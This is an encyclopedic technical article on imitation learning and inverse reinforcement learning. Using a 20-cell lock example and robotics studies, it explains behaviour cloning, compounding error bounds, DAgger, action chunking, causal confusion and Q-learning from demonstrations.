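# Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning: training an agent from another controller's trajectories

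## What a learner can take from another controller's behaviour

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns a task from recordings of another controller that already performs it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of recording to infer the reward function, a numerical score, that the recorded controller seems to pursue. Both are closely related to reinforcement learning, in which the agent starts with a reward function and learns by trial and error to collect a lot of reward.

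The controller in the recording is called the demonstrator. It is often a person with a joystick or a steering wheel, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also allow for an existing control program, historical data or a mixture of several demonstrators. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", although not every demonstrator is skilled. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other terms for imitation learning.

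### A lock with 20 cells

An agent moves along a row of 20 cells, each with two buttons, A and B. One button in each cell is correct, with no pattern from cell to cell. The correct button moves the agent to the next cell, and the wrong one sends it back to cell 1. Pressing the correct button in cell 20 opens a lock, gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. There is no other reward.

The *state* is the cell the agent stands in, and the *action* is the button it presses. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 on the lock, but rarely on a real robot, because its wheels slip and its motors are noisy. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Always pressing A is a policy, and so is tossing a coin to choose the button. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states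 and actions from one run, with the rewards if anyone recorded them. The *horizon* is the number of steps in a run, which is 20 if the agent makes no mistakes.

A reward is usually multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent has to wait for it. A flawless run on the lock is therefore worth γ¹⁹ at its start, or about 0.83 if γ is 0.99 and 0.14 if γ is 0.9. Without discounting, an agent that wandered for a million steps before opening the lock would score 1, the same as an agent that went straight through.

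The last definition is the one that does most of the work in reinforcement learning. The *Q-function* of a policy gives, for each state and action, the total discounted reward to expect after taking that action and following the policy from then on. The Q-function of the best possible policy, Q\*, satisfies what Gammelli and colleagues present as the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

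Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the next states the dynamics might produce. Q\* is hard to obtain, but an agent that knew it would not have to plan. In each cell, it would compare the Q\* values of the two buttons and press the one with the larger value.

### Why trial and error is slow here

A learner that starts with every Q-value at zero has no reason to prefer either button, and it goes on having none until it opens the lock for the first time. Suppose it presses at random until then. Write E(k) for the average number of steps it needs to get through the first k cells. To get through one more, it needs those E(k) steps and one further press, and half the time that press sends it back to begin again:

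E(k+1) = E(k) + 1 + ½ E(k+1), so E(k+1) = 2E(k) + 2.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and, in general, 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 cells the average is 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 steps, whereas one demonstration takes 20. At one button press per second, the average would be 24 days for 20 cells and 68 years for 30.

Locks of this kind are a standard example in the theory of exploration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version with runs of fixed length, where an agent that does not adapt its exploration has to guess every action of a run at once. With 20 steps, its chance of success is one in 1,048,576 per run. The textbook uses the lock to show the weakness of ε-greedy, a popular rule that usually takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally takes a random one. In problems with only one decision per round, ε-greedy is only somewhat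 inefficient. Its regret, the reward it loses relative to the best policy, grows over T rounds like T^(2/3), where √T is achievable. On the lock, its regret grows exponentially with the number of steps in a run. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a harder "diabolical" lock with 100 steps and ten actions, on which random play earns the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

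A learner could do far better on the 20 cells by remembering which button had sent it back from each cell and never pressing that button there again. It would then open the lock within 230 steps, even if its first guess was wrong in every cell. But this method assumes that being sent back is bad. Somebody had to supply that assumption, because the reward is zero for both buttons in the first 19 cells and so doesn't contain that information.

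A demonstration can also supply it. *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning* (Whitehead, 1991) analyses how much search time this can save in a class of regular, easily analysed state spaces. Unbiased Q-learning can need search time exponential in the depth of the space. A learner that watches another agent needs time at most linear in the number of states and, under suitable conditions, only proportional to the length of the solution, which is 20 for the lock.

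The lock is an extreme example. Many tasks give some reward along the way, and a computer can simulate two million button presses very quickly. Gammelli and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may be the better choice where experience is easy to generate, as with a good simulator. Recordings are worth using when steps are slow, expensive or dangerous, or when nobody can write down the reward.

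### Three uses of one recording

A recording of a flawless run contains 20 pairs, each made up of a cell and the button pressed there. The simplest way to use them is to copy the demonstrator. *Behaviour cloning* does this through supervised learning, with the state as input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. The resulting policy opens the lock without the learner having to discover that opening it earns a reward.

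A reinforcement learner with its own reward can also train on the pairs. If the recording includes the rewards, its last step contains the reward that random play takes two million steps to find. This kind of learning is *off-policy*, because the learner uses data from one policy (the demonstrator's) to improve another.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a demonstrator's recorded behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. An agent can then learn to pursue that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

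The three uses are easier to tell apart when the recording contains a mistake, since after a flawless one they can all end with an agent that opens the lock in 20 steps. Suppose the demonstrator reaches cell 13, presses the wrong button, is sent back to cell 1, and then opens the lock without another mistake. The recording now has 33 steps and contains each button once for cell 13. A copier that reproduces the recorded proportions will press each button half the time in that cell, and will need 33 steps on average, as many as the demonstrator took. A reinforcement learner with a discounted reward can learn from the same 33 steps that the wrong button only causes delay, and stop pressing it. What an IRL method infers depends on what its designer assumed about demonstrators. The wrong press might be treated as a slip, or as evidence that the demonstrator wanted to return to cell 1.

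The three uses also differ in what they require.

| Use of the recording | Reward labels | Further interaction with the task | A demonstrator who can be queried | Known dynamics | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the actions | No | No | Not required, but useful | No | A policy, normally no better than the demonstrator's |
| Feed a reinforcement learner | Yes, or a reward function to compute them from | Usually | No | No, though a learned model can help | A policy that may be better than the demonstrator's |
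| Infer the reward | No | Depends on the method | No | In the original formulation, yes | A reward function, and a policy after further learning |

Several of these entries have exceptions. Gammelli and colleagues describe a copying method, DAgger, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator then gives the right action for each state the learner reached, so the demonstrator must be available during training. They also describe copying only the top few per cent of trajectories by total reward, which needs reward labels and is harder to distinguish from reinforcement learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list five IRL methods, of which only the oldest, from 2016, trains by acting in the environment. The other four, from 2022 onwards, learn from fixed recordings.

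The table also assumes that the recording includes the actions. A video of somebody cooking shows where the hands went but not what the muscles did. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call data with actions "demonstrations" and data without them "observations". A learner given only observations has to work out how to produce the motion.

A copy that is no better than the original can still be useful. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that a copy of a person can act when the person is not there. A small network trained on the decisions of a slow or memory-intensive algorithm can run in a fixed time, and sometimes on far larger problems than the algorithm could handle.

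A stronger reason to infer a reward is that it can still apply when the task changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a succinct account of an agent's preferences that can transfer to another agent or a somewhat different problem, a point it credits to Stuart Russell. If someone changes the lock's combination, the copied policy no longer opens it, but the reward of 1 for opening it still applies. However, an agent with only that reward would have to go back to its two-million-step search. A reward function that added a small enough bonus for every advance would guide the agent to the new combination quickly. The original recording fits both reward functions equally well, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

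### Early work

The best-known early imitation learner is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a van. He trained the 1988 version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a driver's behaviour. Each picture was paired with the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The van followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

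Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the next version, which introduced a human demonstrator. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes, while the network learned to match the person's steering from the camera image. The network could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Pomerleau had already noticed that someone who drives well stays in the middle of the road and so never shows the network how to get back there. This leaves the network unprepared when its own small errors begin to compound. To remedy this, he shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 more in which the van appeared to be out of place, and corrected the steering to match.

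On a dirt road with a ditch on its right side, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau examined its internal units and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and steered mostly by the ditch. As long as the driver went one way, following the ditch had required the same steering as following the road.

Stefan Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* belongs to the second use, since its learner had a reward of its own. Schaal asked which part of a reinforcement learner a demonstration should initialise: the Q-function, the value function (the same kind of forecast for a state alone), the policy or a model of the dynamics. In one test, a simulated pendulum had to swing itself upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. A learner that started from a copied policy could pump the pendulum up at once, but it took as long to learn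 to balance it at the top as a learner with no demonstration. A learner that built a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, and practised on it for five imagined trials after every real one, needed only two or three real trials to learn the task.

Schaal also had a robot arm balance a pole. The arm needed 10 to 20 trials to learn this on its own, but only one after its cameras had recorded a person doing it for 30 seconds. Most of the gain came from using the recording to learn how the pole moves. The person's policy was hard to extract, partly because people balancing a pole rely on internal state that a camera cannot record. *Robot learning from demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) reports a similar result for a robot arm on the swing-up task. Mimicking the demonstrated motion failed, but planning with a learned model and a learned reward function worked.

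Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment. The related inverse problem of optimal control is much older. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Rudolf Kalman posed it in 1964 and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input.

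In 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell gave the first treatment of inverse reinforcement learning for Markov decision processes, the formal name for tasks that, like the lock, have states, actions, dynamics and rewards. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and proposes two uses for the inferred reward function. It can be used to train an apprentice, or it can be the result itself, when the aim is to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

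## Copying actions by supervised learning

The simplest objective for behaviour cloning is to disagree with the demonstrator as rarely as possible. With M recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, and a set Π of candidate policies, this means:

choose π in Π to minimise (1/M) Σᵢ 1[π(sᵢ) ≠ aᵢ]

The bracket is worth 1 if the policy's action differs from the recorded one and 0 if it matches, so this is the *0-1 loss*. It suits a policy that outputs a single action. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the *log loss*, which penalises the policy for making the recorded action improbable:

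choose π in Π to minimise −(1/M) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The log loss for a recorded state-action pair is 0.1 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. Engineers train neural networks on the log loss because it changes smoothly as the network's weights change, while the 0-1 loss changes in jumps. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model uses the same formula, with the next piece of text as the action. For continuous actions such as steering angles, engineers commonly use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, which amounts to the log loss of a policy with Gaussian noise of fixed size.

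Neither formula contains the dynamics. Both average over the states that the demonstrator visited, and a learner that acts for itself may visit others.

### How one mistake leads to more

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that steers a kart in a video game. A person drives some laps, and linear regression is then used to predict the steering from the pixels on the screen. The resulting controller soon drives off the road. A small steering error moves the kart away from the middle of the road, so the next image is unlike most of the training images and the next error is likely to be larger. Overfitting does not explain the failure, because the errors on held-out images are close to the training errors. Using a very large set of recordings does not help either.

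Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Their bound has a short derivation when the demonstrator is deterministic. Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner's action at step t differs from the demonstrator's, in the states the demonstrator reaches at that step, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the run.

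Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is in the states it trained on. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that mistake the training error gives no assurance about anything, and the learner may lose 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. Adding up the possibilities gives

extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T²ε.

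Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. In the worst case, the learner errs only on the first step, with probability Tε, and an error there makes it incur a loss on all T steps.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is uninformative because a run has only 100 steps to lose. The actual average loss depends on whether the learner recovers from its mistakes. If it never recovers, it loses step t whenever it has made a mistake at step t or earlier, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing these probabilities over the 100 steps gives an average loss of 37.2. If it recovers after losing one step to each mistake, the average loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The policy is 99% accurate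 in both cases, so accuracy alone does not predict how well it will perform.

The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. If the agent makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000 and never recovers, the average loss is about 0.5 steps in a run of 100 and 2 steps in a run of 200. Bagnell suggests reading T as how long one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the run. For example, a driver who gets back to the middle of the lane within three seconds of a mistake has a short effective horizon, however long the journey.

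### Asking the demonstrator again

If the trouble is that the learner reaches states without training data, the obvious cure is to collect data in those states. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, does this in four steps:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a policy on the pairs.
2. Let that policy control the system, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator give the action it would take in each of those states. These actions go into the data, but nobody carries them out.
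4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In one variant, the demonstrator chooses some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that no later policy will visit.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the kart game on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. The learner received an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and adjusted its steering five times a second. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 pairs. Cloning did not improve with more laps because the person's laps were so similar. Bagnell reports that it failed three to four times per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Both methods used the same kind of linear controller,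 so DAgger's better result came from its training data.

A second test used the platform game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped before it got close to an obstacle, so its recordings contained no example of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states and the next policies learned to get out of them.

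How much DAgger can gain depends on how quickly the demonstrator could repair a mistake. This property is *recoverability*. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future cost if the learner takes action a in state s and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the run. The task has recoverability u if one wrong action never raises this cost by more than u:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π\*(s)) ≤ u for every action a and every state s the learner reaches,

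where π\* is the demonstrator's policy. To turn this into a bound, imagine that the learner controls the first t steps of a run and the demonstrator controls the rest. With t = 0 the cost is the demonstrator's, and with t = T it is the learner's. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step, which makes no difference if they agree and costs at most u if they don't. Over T steps, the learner's extra cost is therefore at most uTε.

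The ε in this bound is the error rate in the states that the learner reaches. DAgger trains on those states, while cloning doesn't measure the error there. If u = 1, the policy with a 1% error rate loses at most 1 step over 100 steps. At the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again. The lock with 20 cells also has a large u, because a wrong press in cell 20 loses 20 steps even if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

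The guarantee for DAgger also assumes that a single policy can fit all the aggregated data fairly well. That data includes strange states from early rounds, so the lowest achievable ε may be higher than on the demonstrator's own runs. The guarantee applies to at least one of the policies trained along the way, not necessarily the last.

Labelling states for DAgger is a burden for human demonstrators. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) notes that DAgger requires an action for every state the learner visits, including many that neither a person nor a good learner would ever enter. People also steer badly when the car does not respond to the wheel, reacting late and then overcorrecting. In the paper's method, the person watches and takes over only when necessary. The method treats a takeover as evidence that the car was in a bad state, and the absence of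 one as evidence that the learner is driving well enough. A learner trained this way learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of human control, or about one minute of driving.

### When recordings alone are enough

The usual argument for asking the demonstrator again is that it improves the bound from T²ε to uTε. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a 2024 result by Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra that weakens this argument. They showed that cloning with the log loss can match the horizon dependence of online methods such as DAgger, assuming a deterministic demonstrator, a learner that uses the same policy at every time step, and a set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own.

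A simplified case shows why the factor of T disappears. Suppose the learner chooses among a million deterministic policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. The log loss is infinite for any candidate that disagrees with the recordings even once, so the learner chooses a policy that reproduces every recorded run. A bad candidate, one that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere in at least 1% of runs, has at most a 0.99²⁰⁰⁰ chance of reproducing 2,000 recorded runs, or about one in 500 million. Even with a million bad candidates, the chance that any of them reproduces all the recorded runs is below 0.2%.

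This calculation doesn't depend on the length of a run, T. A surviving policy departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 1% of runs, so even if it loses everything in those runs, it loses less than 1% of the total reward. With up to 1 point per step, that is an average of less than 1 point per run for runs of 100 steps and less than 10 for runs of 1,000, so the limit on the loss grows in proportion to T. If the total reward in a run has a fixed ceiling, as on the lock, the limit does not grow with T.

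The assumption of one policy for all time steps is essential. If a learner picks a separate policy for each of 100 steps, with a million choices at each step, it has 10⁶⁰⁰ combinations to rule out instead of 10⁶. The number of recordings it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That logarithm is now 100 times larger, which brings back the second factor of T.

Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on an Atari game. As the horizon increased, regret, the shortfall from the demonstrator's reward, did not grow in Walker2d and fell slightly in the Atari game.

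Their result does not cover a learner that cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, which statisticians call *misspecification*. With such a learner, more recordings eventually stop helping, because even the best candidate policy has an error rate above zero, and that error can compound as in the original bound. Bagnell considers it far too strict in general to assume that the true policy is among the candidates. Probably no linear function of 475 pixels reproduces a person's steering exactly, which may be partly why more laps did not improve the kart's driving.

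### Continuous actions

The elimination argument also assumes that the learner's action either matches the expert's or doesn't. This suits discrete actions such as button presses, but a learner will never predict a steering angle to the last decimal. Under the 0-1 loss, predicting 10.001 degrees when the driver steered 10 is a mistake, so the error rate is 100% and the T²ε bound is useless. With continuous actions, performance depends on whether small deviations grow or shrink. A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 13.8 after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% per step practically vanishes.

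Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, even in stable systems, the learner's error in operation can exceed the error achievable on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. In their construction, the dynamics and the demonstrator are both smooth and deterministic. The dynamics are also *exponentially stable*, both without control and under the demonstrator's control, which means that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The theorem applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, as long as the policy it returns is smooth, depends only on the current state, and is either deterministic or has the same random noise in every state.

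The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to tell which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate either demonstrator poorly. A learner that imitates closely enough to do well on the recorded states destabilises one of the two systems.

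This is consistent with the result of Foster and colleagues because the two theorems use different measures of error. Foster and colleagues require the learner's action probabilities to be close to the demonstrator's, which a learner can achieve when the set of actions is finite. Simchowitz and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee this when the demonstrator is deterministic and its actions are continuous. Their theorem also concerns the worst task in a family, and errors may do far less harm in most tasks. In Walker2d, for example, the actions are continuous joint torques, but regret did not grow with the horizon.

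In a simulation of the hard system, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted further and further from the demonstrator. Taking random actions or no action started out worse but accumulated no error, and both ended up ahead of every learned policy. The best learned policies did not meet the theorem's conditions. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning and improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time.

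In *action chunking*, the policy looks at the state once, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out some or all of them before it looks again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in error if the system is stable without feedback. More frequent feedback normally improves control, but a learned policy reacts to its own deviations in a slightly wrong way, and each reaction can enlarge the next deviation. During a chunk the policy does not react, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the deviation.

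The condition holds for many robot arms. Their policies often output a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and holds it against disturbances. An inverted pendulum with no such controller would fall over in the middle of a chunk. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system is unstable without feedback, the error grows exponentially in the worst case for any method that uses only the demonstrator's ordinary recordings.

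The remedy in that case is to change the recordings. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during the task, so that the recordings include small deviations and the demonstrator's responses to them. They prove that this is enough if the demonstrator can recover from such disturbances. Pomerleau's shifted and rotated road images served the same purpose, but he had to calculate the corrections himself. In simulations of a running robot, adding noise did about as well as more advanced methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than adding noise, because an unskilled learner mostly reaches states that are not worth learning about.

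### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict the recorded actions well by relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions instead of what causes them. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. An early example is Pomerleau's network, which steered by the ditch beside the road.

A learner is especially likely to rely on the demonstrator's previous action, because it usually matches the current one. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian from step 41 to step 60 of a 100-step recording, and the learner's input includes whether the brake was on at the previous step. The rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only at steps 41 and 61, so it is 98% accurate on the recording. But a car that follows this rule starts with the brake off and never brakes. Showing the learner a brake light on the dashboard would have the same effect as including the previous action. Giving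 the learner more information can therefore make the learned policy worse, even as its error on the recordings falls.

More recordings of the same kind do not remove the correlation. DAgger can break it because, when the learner drives towards the pedestrian without braking, the demonstrator labels every step "brake" even though the brake was off just before. Collecting those labels would require a simulator or a very alert safety driver. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim et al., 2026) takes a more general approach and develops a graphical condition for when behaviour cloning reaches the demonstrator's performance. To apply it, a designer needs a diagram of which variables influence which, including those the learner cannot observe.

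### Demonstrators who know more than the learner

Sometimes the learner's input doesn't include the information that caused the action. The planner in the Mario experiment had access to the game's full internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while its copy worked from features of the screen. Roboticists often create this situation on purpose. They train a demonstrator in a simulator that gives it the exact position and speed of everything, then train a second policy to copy it using only camera images.

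Suppose the combination of the 20-cell lock changes before every run, and the demonstrator has a list of the correct buttons. Over many recordings, each button is correct half the time in each cell. The copier learns to press each with probability one half, which is the best possible prediction from what it can see. It therefore presses buttons at random, which is the two-million-step search again. Because the recordings contain no mistakes, the copier also can't learn from them that it would help to remember which button has just failed.

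DAgger does better on this lock if the learner has a memory. When a wrong press sends the learner back and it later returns to the same cell, the demonstrator labels the other button as correct. The learner can learn from this not to repeat a failed press, and then needs about 125 steps on average. But DAgger can't teach an action whose only purpose is to gain information. If a switch on the wall lit up the combination, a demonstrator who already knew it would never label pressing the switch as the right action.

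Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, analyse this kind of copying as a form of misspecification. They define the *decodability error* at a given step as the average probability that the learner's best guess about the hidden state is wrong, given everything it has observed so far. If the learner draws a state from its beliefs and does what the demonstrator would do there, its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, falls short of the demonstrator's by at most twice the sum of the decodability errors over all steps. With an error of 0.001 at every step, the bound is 0.2 for 100 steps and 0.4 for 200. The possible loss grows with the horizon even though the learner knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, because it still has to guess the state.

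Randomness in the dynamics can make copying less effective. In a simplified model, Song and colleagues find that copying can compete with ordinary reinforcement learning from images when the dynamics are deterministic, but that random dynamics can leave an error that no amount of data removes. They then trained simulated walkers, including a dog and a humanoid, and found that copying became less competitive as they added more noise to the motors. The best demonstrator for the target environment was not always the best one to copy. A demonstrator trained with extra motor noise could produce a better copy, which they link to the demonstrator's smoother behaviour.

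### From 12 to 200 demonstrations

None of these theorems gives the number of recordings that a particular robot needs. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this number for one task on a robot arm that costs a few hundred dollars in parts. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket while ignoring two red ones. One person recorded all the demonstrations by remote control. Each took about 17 seconds, so 100 of them amount to less than half an hour of recorded motion.

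Cowling compared four methods, all of which use action chunking. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task only from these demonstrations, except for an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take a written instruction as well as camera images. Their developers had already trained them on recordings from other robots. The table gives successes out of the number of attempts.

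| Method | 12 demos | 25 demos | 50 demos | 100 demos | 200 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5, whole action module retrained | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle openings removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

The earlier training gave π0.5 a large advantage with 12 or 25 demonstrations. ACT had caught up by 100, and its lead there could be due to chance. With 12 demonstrations, ACT's gripper usually closed away from the ball. With 25 and 50, it reached the ball in most attempts but often lost its grip. With 100 or more, it nearly always reached the ball and delivered it.

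Cowling kept the number of training steps fixed, so a larger set of demonstrations meant fewer passes over each one. π0.5 went through the 12 demonstrations 31 times but the 200 demonstrations only about twice, so its training may have ended too early. The flat stretches therefore don't show that more demonstrations no longer help. Which weights were trained mattered more for π0.5 than the amount of data. A recipe that adjusted only 0.07% of its weights succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts, compared with 130 of 200 for the recipe in the table.

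Two of the methods often failed to move the arm at all. The recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator started. Diffusion Policy, trained on the untrimmed recordings, failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts, and SmolVLA failed to start in 94 of 200. After Cowling removed the pauses and retrained Diffusion Policy, it failed to start in 15 of 150. The untrimmed recordings pair the opening image with staying still many times, and no image shows the operator's decision to begin.

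Chunk length may explain part of the difference between methods. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds ahead, so for the opening frames the correct prediction is to stay still for the whole chunk. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually includes the first movement, and it started every time. But π0.5 never froze, even though it predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and was trained on the same untrimmed recordings, and Cowling does not explain why.

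## Using recorded trajectories to start a value function

Copying uses only the states and actions in a recording. If the recording also includes rewards, a learner can estimate a Q-function from it and then take the action with the highest value, whether or not the demonstrator usually took it. The standard method is Q-learning, which starts from arbitrary values and revises one of them for each step. Suppose some controller took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The update is

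Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If the run ended at that step, the bracket is just r. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate.

The Q-learning update does not depend on who chose a or why. The task determines the reward and the next state, and it responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The maximum is over all the actions the learner could take in s′, whichever one the demonstrator took. Q-learning is therefore off-policy and can learn from a demonstrator's steps without copying the demonstrator.

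Christopher Watkins proved that a table of Q-values leads to an optimal policy if the data include every action in every state infinitely often, as Lin (1992) notes in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. Demonstrations never come close to meeting this condition, especially those from a good demonstrator, who avoids most of the available actions.

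### One demonstration on the lock

In the 20-cell lock, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, each update replaces the old value. All 40 values, two per cell, start at zero. The learner works through a flawless recording from the last step to the first. The press in cell 20 opened the lock, so its value becomes 1. The press in cell 19 led to a cell whose best value is now 1, so its value becomes 0.9. The press in cell 18 gets 0.81, and so on back to cell 1, where the correct button gets 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135. After these 20 updates, every correct button has a positive value and every wrong one is still at zero, so an agent that presses the button with the higher value in each cell will open the lock.

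Processing the same recording forwards is much slower. On the first pass, the learner updates cells 1 to 19 while every value they depend on is still zero, so only the value in cell 20 changes. The second pass changes cell 19, and cell 1 reaches 0.135 only on the twentieth. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Smart, 2002) gives the general rule that a trajectory of n states needs at least n forward passes. Smart's program therefore stored steps until a reward arrived and then processed them backwards, much as Lin had done ten years earlier.

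A learning rate of 1 works here because the lock is deterministic. Smart used 0.2, and at that rate one backward pass over the lock recording would give the first press a value of only about 10⁻¹⁵. Any error in the values would swamp a number that small, so learners usually replay a recording many times.

The recording with a mistake in cell 13 is no harder to use. After a backward pass, the correct button in that cell has a value of 0.9⁷, or 0.478. The wrong button leads back to cell 1, so its value is 0.9 × 0.135, or 0.122. The Q-learner therefore always presses the correct button.

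### Teaching a robot by driving it

Lin called his recordings "taught lessons" and pointed out that the teacher need not be an expert, because the learner works out for itself what each demonstrated action is worth. He tested two lessons, recorded by playing the game himself, in a simulation where an agent gathers food on a grid while four enemies chase it. The lessons made almost no difference in an easier version of the task. In a harder version they sped up learning, but the agent's final performance was about the same with or without them.

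The lessons mattered more for a robot that had to dock with a battery charger. Docking required bumping into the charger, but without lessons the robot soon learned to avoid obstacles and so never did. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned quickly. Lin had put the robot's lessons together by hand as sequences of experience. Smart and Kaelbling (2002), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, object that this takes detailed knowledge of how the robot moves and what its sensors register, and that learning fails if the knowledge is wrong. They instead recorded experience from the robot itself.

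The method has two phases. In the first, a simple program or a person with a joystick controls the robot, while the learner updates its Q-function from the observed states, actions and rewards. In the second, the learner takes control and uses ordinary Q-learning. The programmer decides when to switch.

The main test was to drive down a corridor. A fixed rule set the forward speed, and the robot had to learn how fast to turn, given its distance from the end, its position between the walls and its angle to a target point ahead. The robot received a reward of 10 at the end of the corridor and nothing before that. In the first phase, the demonstrator was a one-line program that turned the robot in proportion to the angle. Smart and Kaelbling changed the strength of this response from run to run to vary the data. After every five runs, they paused learning and tested the learned policy from ten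 starting positions.

After 30 first-phase runs, the learned policy reached the end in significantly fewer steps than the best of the runs it was trained on. The learner then took control and did worse on the next test. Smart and Kaelbling saw such a dip in many tasks and attribute it to the learner reaching situations that the demonstrator had not shown it. Cloned policies have the same problem, but a Q-learner receives rewards in the new situations and can learn from them. After 35 second-phase runs, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best that one of the researchers could do with the joystick, though with ten runs per test, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

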